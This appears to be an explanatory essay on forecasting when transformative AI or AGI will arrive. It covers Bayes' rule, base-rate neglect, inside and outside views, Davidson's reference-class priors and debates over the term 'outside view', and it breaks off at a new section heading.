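# Setting a prior for when transformative AI will arrive: base rates, reference classes and updating

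## What it means to set a prior before weighing the arguments

Most forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human beings start with how capable present systems are, how fast they are improving, and what they still lack. A forecaster can instead start with how often comparable things have happened, use that frequency as a starting probability, which statisticians call a prior, and then adjust it for the evidence about AI itself.

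The most detailed attempt at this is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting from which people usually date the field of AI. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI research, and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. The person learns nothing else, so never hears of a chess program beating a champion or a chatbot passing an exam. Davidson asks how likely this person, at the start of 2021 and after 64 years of "not yet", should think it is that AGI will arrive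 by some later date.

The person in isolation still knows that a well-funded scientific field has AGI as its explicit aim, and that such fields have produced many remarkable technologies over the last few centuries. These facts raise the probability of AGI. The person also knows that AGI would change the world enormously and that changes of that size are very rare, which lowers the probability. Davidson's central answer was about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. He offers these as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and expects other people using his framework to get different numbers.

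### Bayes' rule in odds form

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a particular body of evidence into account. The posterior is the probability afterwards. What carries the one into the other is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4:

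posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a bank runs software that checks card payments for fraud. One payment in a thousand is fraudulent. The software flags 95% of the fraudulent payments and mistakenly flags 2% of the honest ones. If it flags a payment, how likely is that payment to be fraudulent?

A flagged payment has about a 4.5% probability of being fraudulent. The prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. The software flags 95% of frauds and 2% of honest payments, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 95 divided by 2, or 47.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 47.5 to 999, or roughly 1 to 21. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 100,000 payments, the software flags 95 of the 100 frauds and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest payments, so 95 of the 2,093 flagged payments are fraudulent. The flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the probability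 of fraud by 45, but the payment is still very probably honest. Anyone who answers 95%, the share of frauds the software catches, has left out the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases.

### Kahneman and Tversky on neglected base rates

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) showed how readily people make this mistake. In one experiment, 114 graduate students of psychology read a short sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather unsociable young man with a taste for corny puns and science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be a graduate student in each. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities and education. Yet a separate group had estimated that about 20% of all graduate students were in humanities and education and about 7% in computer science, so the prior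 odds were about 3 to 1 in favor of humanities and education.

A sketch can overturn odds of 3 to 1 if it is accurate and fits computer scientists more than three times as well. The students did not think the sketch was that good. They had been told that a psychologist wrote it while Tom was still at school, using projective tests (which interpret a person's responses to ambiguous material), and they estimated that predictions based on such tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time. Yet they still relied on the sketch, as their rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with how much Tom resembled the typical student of each field and a negative correlation with the base rates.

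In another experiment in the same paper, two groups read the same five descriptions of professional men. One group was told that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other was told that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given description was of an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher in the second group, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels. For example, a description that moves a reader from 30% to 50% should move a reader who starts at 70% to about 84%. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

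The subjects neglected the base rate even when given an uninformative description. When asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, they correctly gave their group's base rate, 70% or 30%. But one of the five descriptions was of "Dick", aged 30, married, able, and well liked by his colleagues, and Kahneman and Tversky had written it to contain nothing about his job. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups.

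In these puzzles, the experimenter supplied the base rate or everybody more or less knew it. The results show that people disregard a good base rate when they are given a story. Finding a base rate for an event that has never happened is a separate difficulty, and for AGI it is the larger one.

### The curriculum project, and the inside and outside views

Kahneman ran into the same error in his own work. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, when the team had a syllabus and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the full draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from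 the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

The estimate Fox had written on his own slip of paper was as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the relevant history but had not connected it with the question. The team heard him out, argued for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it.

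Kahneman writes that it was "surely a fluke" that the answer fell within Fox's range, and Fox's survey was one man's recollection of some other teams, so the case for the method has to rest on general grounds. He takes from the episode the idea of a baseline prediction, which is the prediction we would make about a case if we knew only its category. We then adjust it using what we know about the particular case. If all we know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, our best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If we then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, we raise the guess.

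Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, turned this into a procedure. They separate "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. They call forecasting from singular information alone the internal approach, and suggest why it leads planners to underestimate how long projects take. A building is finished on time only if no strike, late delivery, freak weather or other mishap delays it. Planners overlook each mishap because it is unlikely, but if there are ten independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The external approach bases the forecast on how long similar buildings usually take, so planners don't have to foresee which mishap will happen.

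Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable.
2. Find or estimate the spread of outcomes in that class.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well estimates of this type predict outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the average of the class, and move it further the worse such estimates predict.

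In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a predictability of 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. The publisher's impression of the book still counts, but it gets less weight. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

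The names that stuck came later. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers treat their problems as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and so arrive at overly optimistic forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios. They called this the inside view, and retold the curriculum story to illustrate it: Kahneman and Lovallo give the team's estimates as 18 to 30 months and date the project to 1976. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is the outside view, or reference class forecasting. (People have since stretched the pair to cover other contrasts, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes.)

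In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky held that some forecasting problems are essentially unique, with little or no relevant distributional data, so the expert has only singular information to go on. One of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. The arrival of AGI looks much more like that than like the sales of a novel, which is a difficulty for Davidson's project. Davidson grants most of this. He calls each of his reference-class arguments fairly weak, but hopes that several weak arguments from different classes can still narrow the range of reasonable answers.

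A base rate is a type of data, while a prior is whatever someone believed before the next batch of evidence came in. The two often coincide, but they differ in the isolation experiment. The probability that Davidson's isolated person holds in 2021 already reflects 64 years of failure, so it is a posterior relative to what they believed in 1956, but still a prior relative to everything they have not been told about actual AI systems.

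### Reasons to start away from the arguments

One reason for a forecaster to set aside the most directly relevant evidence at first is that vivid detail can distract from base rates. Being warned does not seem to help much. In another of the 1973 experiments, Kahneman and Tversky told some subjects that descriptions like the ones before them allowed correct predictions 55% of the time, and told others 27%. The second group should have relied more on base rates, but they only reported less confidence, and their rankings of the possibilities were no closer to the base rates than the first group's. Coherence can also mislead. In a study described in Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report, subjects made much the same prediction about a student from a single B as from an A and a C together, but were far more confident with the single B, even though it gave them less information. People tend to trust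 a fluent account of how AGI will come about, or of why it cannot, more than they should because it has the same kind of internal consistency. Writing down a number before reading the account gives some protection against this.

Forecasters' motives can also bias their estimates. Kahneman and Tversky thought wishful thinking was only part of why plans go wrong, since people underestimate durations even when they are penalized for it. In *Delusions of Success*, a letter replying to a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2003) argued that they underrated a cruder cause, the deliberate distortion of forecasts to get ventures started. Many of those who forecast AGI build it, invest in it or campaign about it, and an intricate argument gives their preferences many chances to affect the result. A base rate gives fewer, though someone still has to choose the reference class and can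 pick one that gives the answer they want.

The third problem is that outsiders, and often insiders, cannot check the arguments one at a time. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists what an inside view of AGI has to settle: how much computation training would take and when it will be affordable, which problems remain and how long each will last, and how far today's best systems fall short. These are hard judgments, and the forecaster may also be wrong about what the steps are. Small disagreements also compound. If a scenario needs five things to go right, someone who gives each an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have gone right, ends up at 33%, while someone who gives each 90% ends up at 59%. The available evidence may not be precise enough to show which estimate is better. And if there are several routes to AGI but the forecaster has thought of only one, multiplying the probabilities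 of its steps gives too low a figure.

A prior tells a reader how strong the evidence must be to justify a given conclusion, though it does not settle any of these disputes. To go from Davidson's 8% to an even chance, a reader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11.5. A persuasive case for early AGI is that strong only if the reader would be about 11.5 times as likely to meet it in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it does not. Clever and well-informed people can produce persuasive cases in both worlds, and to the extent that they do, the ratio is closer to 1 and the reader should hardly change their estimate.

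The opposite worry is that the details may be most of what anyone knows about AGI, so a method that begins by setting them aside begins with the weakest evidence. Davidson concedes that his framework excludes how close researchers are to AGI and how quickly they are approaching it, and that some people consider this the most important evidence.

### AGI, transformative AI and the steps of the method

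Davidson defines AGI by what programs can do and at what price. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson regards those two revolutions as the only good candidates for technological change on that scale in the last 10,000 years. He expects AGI to have such an effect, since it would let people automate nearly all cognitive labor. But either could exist without the other, at least for a time. AI that fell short of humans at some tasks might still transform the economy, and AGI might exist for some years before firms and governments reorganized around it. Davidson's probabilities are for AGI, so they are only a rough guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

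Getting from the isolation experiment to a usable number takes several steps, most of which involve a choice that reasonable people make differently:

1. State the event and the date exactly enough that two people could agree on whether it had happened.
2. Choose reference classes. Davidson uses four, among them ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society.
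3. Test whether AGI is enough like the members of each class for their record to carry over.
4. Convert the years without AGI into a probability. This takes a starting estimate of how hard AGI is and a rule for how far each failure should lower the estimate.
5. Decide what counts as an attempt (a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, an increase in computing power) and the date from which to count.
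6. Combine the priors that result from different choices, giving each a weight.
7. Bring in what the person in isolation never heard, the actual state of AI, and update on it with Bayes' rule.
8. Compare the method's forecasts, and those of its rivals, with what has happened since.

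## Stating the question and choosing reference classes

### What would count as AGI

In Davidson's isolation experiment, the yearly reports that AGI has not yet arrived are evidence only if the person sending them could recognize it. His definition of AGI can be met by a single program or a collection of narrow ones. The definition is ambiguous, because "virtually any cognitive task" doesn't specify a percentage and "any human" could mean a typical adult or the best specialist in each field. This ambiguity did not matter up to 2020, because no system came close to meeting the definition under any interpretation.

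The sender's job got harder in September 2026, when OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) gave Astra two scores on the same set of interactive puzzles, 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the software it played through, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. *AGI has arrived*, an article in Expansión (September 2026), reported that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that Astra was AGI. Other tests don't settle the matter either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra scored 3%. That score isn't clear evidence that Astra falls short of humans, because no human had solved these problems, and a good mathematician with $300 worth of time for each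 might have scored nothing.

People who refuse to call a system AGI after it passes an old test may be moving the goalposts, or they may have learned that the test was poor evidence. A reader quoted in the newsletter thezvi saw a mix of both. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, so it makes sense to write down the tasks, the human standard, the budget and the judge beforehand. Davidson's method counts the years of failure to build AGI, which reach 70 at the end of 2026 unless a system has already qualified, in which case there is nothing left to forecast.

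A more demanding definition can be easier to check. One suggestion from Davidson's reviewers is to define AGI as the point at which machines have taken over 90% of present-day jobs. That includes physical work, such as roofing and nursing, and it requires employers to have installed the machines. Under this definition nobody needs to argue about Astra, because labor statistics would show that most people still do their jobs. But this point is also further away, so a forecaster who reuses a probability worked out for Davidson's AGI will be too confident of an early date.

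Other definitions are harder to check year by year. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring people into a "new, qualitatively different future". Historians could probably agree on whether that had happened, but people living through its first years might not. Karnofsky therefore focuses on something more specific that he calls PASTA, meaning AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

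The definition also affects which past cases look comparable. If AGI is a machine with certain abilities, the natural comparison is with other machines that people set out to build. If it is an upheaval in how people work, the natural comparison is with earlier upheavals. Davidson uses both kinds of comparison, but admits that his judgments rest on vague concepts. A word like "ambitious" still applies if the definition becomes slightly easier or harder to meet, so he might well end up with the same numbers.

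### From past cases to a first-trial probability

Davidson uses past cases to estimate a first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. A trial here is one calendar year of sustained research. Under his rule for turning this probability into a forecast, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of success within 100 years and an even chance within about 300.

He gets there in three steps:

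1. List the reference classes that seem relevant to how hard the project is.
2. For each class, use data and intuition to find a limit on the first-trial probability or an estimate of it.
3. Weight the results by how relevant each class is, either with a formula or informally.

Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. If researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, the first-trial probability is 1/61. If an invention that automates as much work as AGI comes along less than once a century, the annual chance should be below 1/100. If scientific fields reach their ambitious goals often enough that AGI deserves more than a 5% chance in its first 50 years, the first-trial probability must be above roughly 1/950. Someone who thinks AGI is more like many computer science problems than a single one might give little weight to the 1/61 and settle on a range between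 1/1000 and 1/100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary of the framework, calls the reference classes, together with the upward adjustments from other ways of defining a trial, the framework's most important part. (The summary also misstates Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is his probability of AGI by 2036 on the calendar-year version. The first-trial probability behind it is 1/300, or about 0.3%.) A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and called the whole framework useless. Nobody in 1956 could have observed this probability, but any view about how long AGI will take, even a very spread-out one, implies a view about the chance of getting it in the first year. A better objection is that the implied view may have very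 little support. How much support it has depends on the reference classes.

### Technologies that a scientific field is trying to build

Davidson's most relevant reference class, in his view, is the one of his four that covers ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. He counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts say it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion say it may be possible within a few decades. He judges that AGI meets both conditions, and cites a survey that found forty organizations working on it.

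The examples are in a supplementary document, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. It lists ten histories and gives a mean duration of 78 years, whereas the main report speaks of eleven examples with a median of 75. The two sets of figures agree if the history of DNA counts twice, once up to 1957 and once up to 2020:

| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of electrons or energy quanta, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
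| No knowledge of the strong nuclear force, 1930 | Atom bomb, 1945 | 15 |
| Lavoisier's definition of a chemical element, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| No knowledge that DNA carries genetic information, 1927 | Account of how DNA, RNA and proteins are related, 1957 | 30 |
| The same, 1927 | Fast sequencing and editing of DNA, 2020 | 93 |
| Mostly folk remedies for infections, 1900 | Most of today's classes of antibiotics, 1962 | 62 |
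| No sustained, controlled flight in heavier-than-air machines, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | More than 3 billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | Solar panels supply 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| Electrification begins in the US and Britain, 1880 | Electrification ends, 1960 | 80 |
| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | Steam supplies 80% of US power, 1860 | 148 |

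Many of these are not really members of the class. Physicists in 1895 were not trying to complete the standard model, because they didn't know about most of the things it describes. The last four rows mostly measure how long people took to adopt an invention that already worked, though dropping them only lowers the median from 75 to 69. The starting points are also debatable, because people had been trying to fly for a very long time before 1900. The list is evidence that science and engineering can achieve a great deal in a human lifetime or two, rather than evidence of how often fields reach a goal they announced at the start. Davidson acknowledges this in *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, where he says he would ideally have gathered success rates for fields with ambitious goals and calls what he has an intuition pump.

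Davidson gives three estimates of the first-trial probability. The optimistic one, 1/50, treats AGI as similar to the quicker items on the list and gives it an even chance within about 50 years. The conservative one is 1/300. The third, 1/3000, is a lower bound and, unlike the other two, isn't based on the durations. Davidson thinks it would be overconfident to give AGI less than about a 3% chance in a century of sustained work, considering what other fields did in that time, that nobody had made a systematic attempt before 1956, and that the human brain shows general intelligence to be physically possible. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives 3.2% over 100 years. He adds that the true bound is probably higher, at 1/1000, which gives 9%.

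### The fields that failed

A list of successes shows how long success took but not how often such efforts succeed. Fields whose researchers gave up after decades of work rarely appear on such lists, since few people remember them as fields. This survivorship bias can have a very large effect on the first-trial probability.

Suppose the fields that succeeded took a median of 75 years. If every serious field eventually succeeds, half succeed within 75 years, and Davidson's rule gives a first-trial probability of about 1/76. If half of all fields never succeed, only a quarter succeed within 75 years, and the probability drops to about 1/226. It is about 1/526 if three quarters never succeed, and about 1/1,426 if nine in ten never do. The table of examples is equally compatible with all four assumptions.

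*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* raises this problem, and Davidson responds by cutting his conservative estimate by a factor of 3. In the calculation above, this is nearly the same as assuming that half of serious fields fail for good. He has no count of failures to support that figure or any other. He also gives three other reasons to be conservative: AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, it may take the form of thousands of specialized systems that need several separate breakthroughs, and explicit goals may be less likely to succeed than open-ended exploration. But his uncorrected range was 1/100 to 1/50. If he started from the bottom of that range, the correction for missing failures alone gives his final estimate of 1/300, so the other three reasons didn't lower it.

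Davidson has two reasons for not cutting further. First, most experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the successes than a random ambition would be. Second, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps working on AGI during it. Researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so if the trials go on for decades, the project probably has some promise. I think a skeptic can accept this only in part.

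Researchers also keep working on a goal when their field produces useful by-products. AI research has produced useful software for most of its history, which would have kept the field going whether or not AGI was within reach. Alchemists also tried for centuries to make gold, though Davidson could fairly answer that alchemy was not a serious scientific field.

### Two limits drawn from impact

The next two classes only give upper limits. One consists of high-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, and Davidson uses it to check his own method. The main reason for giving AGI a reasonably high first-trial probability is that a serious field is working on it. Serious fields are also working on other technologies that would change the world, and if the method gave each technology a good chance, it would predict far more technological revolutions than anyone expects.

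Davidson supposes that fields were pursuing ten such technologies in 2020, and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 chances, so the current annual chance for each should average less than 1/200. The first-trial probability can be higher, because years of failure have lowered the current chance. Davidson's limit for the first-trial probability is 1/100, which fits if a typical field has failed for about a century. If he expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals instead, the limit becomes 1/300. He considers the check highly relevant in principle but puts "very little stock" in the numbers, which depend on how many technologies someone thinks belong on the list and on a guess about how many will arrive.

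The other class contains developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AGI would be another, so the chance that it arrives in a given year should be lower than the chance that some such development does.

Two transformations in 10,000 years give an annual rate of 1/5,000. Davidson's limit is 1/130, nearly forty times higher, because he assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which has been much faster in recent times than in antiquity. The assumption is reasonable, but it affects the result more than the historical count does. Changing the count also changes the result. If the limit is proportional to the count, one past transformation would give about 1/260 and three would give about 1/87.

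This class can be used to quantify many people's objection that AGI's effects would be too large to be realistic. The resulting first-trial probability, just under 1/130, is not especially small, since it implies a better than 40% chance of AGI in the first century of work. A skeptic could reply that neither revolution was as large as the one AGI would bring, so the class has no members. Davidson concedes that this may be so, and rates the class only "somewhat informative".

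### Mathematical conjectures

The last class has proper data. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long notable mathematical conjectures had taken to resolve. The conjectures were not explicitly selected for difficulty. Davidson reports the result as a chance of about 1/170 that mathematicians resolve a given open conjecture in the next year of research. If that chance stays constant, mathematicians resolve half of all conjectures within about 118 years.

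The class of notable conjectures is less exposed to survivorship bias than the list of technologies, because an unsolved conjecture stays on the list and counts as a failure. It may have the opposite bias, since a conjecture proved within a few months hardly has time to become notable. A list of notable conjectures therefore probably contains too many that stayed open for a long time.

Mathematical conjectures may not be relevant to AGI. A conjecture has an exact statement, needs little equipment, and often attracts only a handful of people at a time, while AGI is a vaguely specified engineering goal with thousands of researchers and expensive computers. Davidson doubts that the two are similar and calls this the least informative class. The rate may also be going out of date, since a base rate for mathematics done by people may not hold once machines contribute. At 1/170 a year, 68 open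 conjectures would produce about 0.4 solutions annually, whereas the 3% that Adamczewski and Bloom report for Astra corresponds to two in one evaluation. The comparison is loose because Erdős problems are not the same population as the conjectures AI Impacts studied, and someone setting a prior in isolation is not supposed to know about Astra.

### How four weak arguments become one range

Davidson's results look like this when put together:

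| Reference class | First-trial probability | His rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies sought in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
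| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He did not find a formula useful for combining them. He favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leans towards the upper end, and says that if he had to pick one number it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify.

The range does not follow strictly from the table. Its top, 1/100, is above the limit of 1/130 from past transformations, and its bottom matches the tighter lower bound that Davidson calls probable in the supplement. The central figure is the conservative estimate from the first class and is compatible with most of the other rows. Davidson also avoids values much above 1/100 because anyone who expected AGI that soon should have been so surprised by its absence in 2020 that they would now take seriously the idea that it is impossible.

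The width of the range matters a good deal. With calendar years as trials and 1956 as the start, the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, estimated from the start of 2021, is 8.9% at 1/100, 4.2% at 1/300 and 1.5% at 1/1000. Two people who otherwise accept the method can therefore differ by a factor of six because they read history differently.

The four arguments are weak because, for each reference class, Davidson lacks good data, the class's relevance is unclear, or both. Classes with better data tend to resemble AGI less. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least, and for the class that resembles it most, Davidson listed examples that came to mind. He says that he put his effort into the framework rather than into finding data, and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of 3 in either direction, perhaps more.

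Davidson hopes that the four classes are stronger together than separately, but this holds only if their errors are at least partly independent. He picked the classes, interpreted them and judged their relevance himself, knowing that AGI had not arrived by 2020. He also says that he sometimes let his sense of a reasonable final answer constrain the inputs, going back and forth until the two agreed. This is a sensible way to avoid absurd results, but it makes the agreement among the four classes weaker confirmation than if four people had each worked out one independently.

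His reviewers thought of quite different classes. Davidson lists their suggestions without working out the numbers:

- extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon
- hard business problems
- the time from the first idea of a technology to its realization, as with computers from Babbage to Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers
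- the gradual automation of work
- the growth of the world economy, with AGI identified with some level of world output

The first of these would pull the estimate down sharply. Of the six ambitions, people have achieved only one, the flight to the moon, after thousands of years of wishing. But for most of that time nobody was able to try, so a forecaster who counts only serious attempts will get a much higher figure. The third class has the same problem, since it took about a century to get from Babbage to Turing and more than two thousand years to get from the Greeks to the Wright brothers.

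### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, with an invented example in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics are correct and apply to John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, but one implies that he should go and the other that he shouldn't. Every person or event has many properties and so belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them.

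Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For John Smith that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, if anybody had kept records of them. If nobody has, the separate frequencies for Englishmen and for consumptives don't determine the frequency for people who are both, and Reichenbach's advice is to collect more data. This works for insurers, who have millions of cases to divide up. For AGI, the narrow class would be technologies that a serious field set out to build and that then transformed society on the scale of the industrial revolution. That class may have no members, so a forecaster has to use a broader one, and there are many to choose from.

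Alan Hájek, one of the academics who reviewed Davidson's report, argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every interpretation of probability that gives people real guidance about what to believe faces some version of the problem. If so, Davidson cannot avoid it by dealing in reasonable degrees of belief instead of frequencies. Hájek's own response is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. There is a probability that John Smith benefits given that he is English, and another given that he is consumptive, but no single correct unconditional probability behind them. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but John Smith still has to choose which to use when deciding whether to go to Madeira.

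A forecaster can use several classes and look into why their estimates differ. Davidson's optimistic estimate of 1/50 from ambitious technologies is well above the limit of 1/130 from past transformations. They differ because the first class is based on what researchers are trying to do and the second on how much would change if they succeeded. The forecaster should therefore investigate whether inventions with larger effects are harder to make. Davidson believes impact is relevant to difficulty, which is a reason to move down from 1/50. Someone who thinks impact depends mostly on what people happen to need could stay closer to 1/50.

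If the disagreement persists after such an inquiry, it is a reason to hold the resulting estimate less firmly. Davidson builds this into the framework and credits Hájek and another reviewer, Jeremy Strasser, with the connection. When a case has links to several classes that differ in average difficulty, each year of failure should change the forecaster's estimate more than it would if the estimate came from one well-matched class.

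## Testing whether a class is close enough to use

The experiments that showed the value of base rates dealt with forecasts like a student's estimate of when she will finish an essay, based on when she finished her last ten. Forecasters may also say they are taking the outside view when they estimate when AGI will arrive by looking at the agricultural and industrial revolutions. How much the experiments support that estimate depends on how closely AGI resembles those revolutions.

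### A large class and a loose analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, recounts some of these experiments in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Researchers asked one group to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group that simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied on that past experience instead of their plans.

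Yudkowsky compares predicting when a student will finish an essay from her record on past essays to drawing one more ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. Her past essays are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and whatever made her late before probably still affects her. If the new case is much less like the old ones than they are like each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy. The analogy may be good, but the shopping experiments provide no evidence for it, because nobody in them made a forecast from cases of a different kind.

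The number of cases matters too. If there are only two past cases and both turned out the same way, the underlying frequency of that outcome could be as low as 22% and still produce that result one time in twenty. With four matching cases it could be as low as 47%, and with 100, 97%. These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the next case is drawn from the same population as the past ones, which is the assumption most in doubt for AGI.

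### What people call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He begins by recalling someone who told him that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's power once AGI exists) must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

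He had noticed people, himself included, using the term for many different practices, including reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, discounting what sounds strange, and stating a prior that came from raw intuition. His list of things people call the inside view is just as mixed, and includes detailed causal models, subject expertise, vivid imagining, and deference to a few trusted people. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, is on both lists.

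Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. His main complaint is that using the same name for other practices gives them the good reputation of reference class forecasting, which they haven't earned. For example, someone who believes AI researchers are biased towards early dates may move an estimate ten years later and call this the outside view. The original research used records of similar cases to correct biases, but this person has chosen one bias out of several and guessed its size.

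He thinks each of these practices is appropriate in some situations, but he asks people to stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and to name what they are doing. The table paraphrases some of his replacements for these terms and adds what a listener could then check.

| Practice | What the speaker could say | What a listener can check |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | AI seems to me more like this than like that | How many cases there are, and how they differ from AI |
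| Trend extrapolation | This quantity has grown steadily, so I am extending the line | Whether the trend has much to do with AGI |
| Averaging methods | I find this model convincing but give it only half the weight | Where the weights came from |
| Bias correction | Things usually take longer than people expect, so I doubled my estimate | Whether past delays justify doubling |
| Deference | I am going by what the markets think | Whether the markets have been right about such things |
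| Discounting the strange | This sounds too much like science fiction | How often claims that sounded like this came true |
| Prior | I find this implausible before looking at the evidence | Whether the prior comes from a class, a model or intuition |

He also suggests the terms "independent impression" for what someone would think without deferring to anyone, and "wild guess" for a number that might have been different yesterday.

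Kokotajlo cites Davidson's four classes as an example of the outside view used properly, with a reference class and a dataset. This is generous, because only the mathematical conjectures came with systematic data. Kokotajlo defines an analogy as something like a reference class with lower standards, which may have few cases and weaker similarities. Davidson's class of economic revolutions has only two cases, so it is an analogy by that definition.

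A later review of *Taboo “Outside View”* on the forum LessWrong was negative, pointing out that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", and that nobody should give up those words. In the forum's jargon, tabooing a word was supposed to mean setting it aside for a while to recall what it was for. The reviewer proposes a milder rule, that people should pause before using the term, consider saying something more specific, and ask others what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger version. He thought their disagreement depended on whether the ban had helped or harmed actual conversations, and he suggested a poll. Both offered only their recollections as evidence.

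Another reviewer agreed with much of the post but kept using both terms. In the reviewer's account, outside-view reasoning looks for patterns and inside-view reasoning looks for mechanisms. It helps to know which kind of argument someone is making, because counterexamples count against a pattern, while a mechanism can fail at any of its steps. But the reviewer adds that neither label makes an argument better. If so, "on the outside view" describes an argument without giving any reason to believe it, and the milder rule is enough to prevent most of the harm Kokotajlo describes.

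### Discounting what sounds strange

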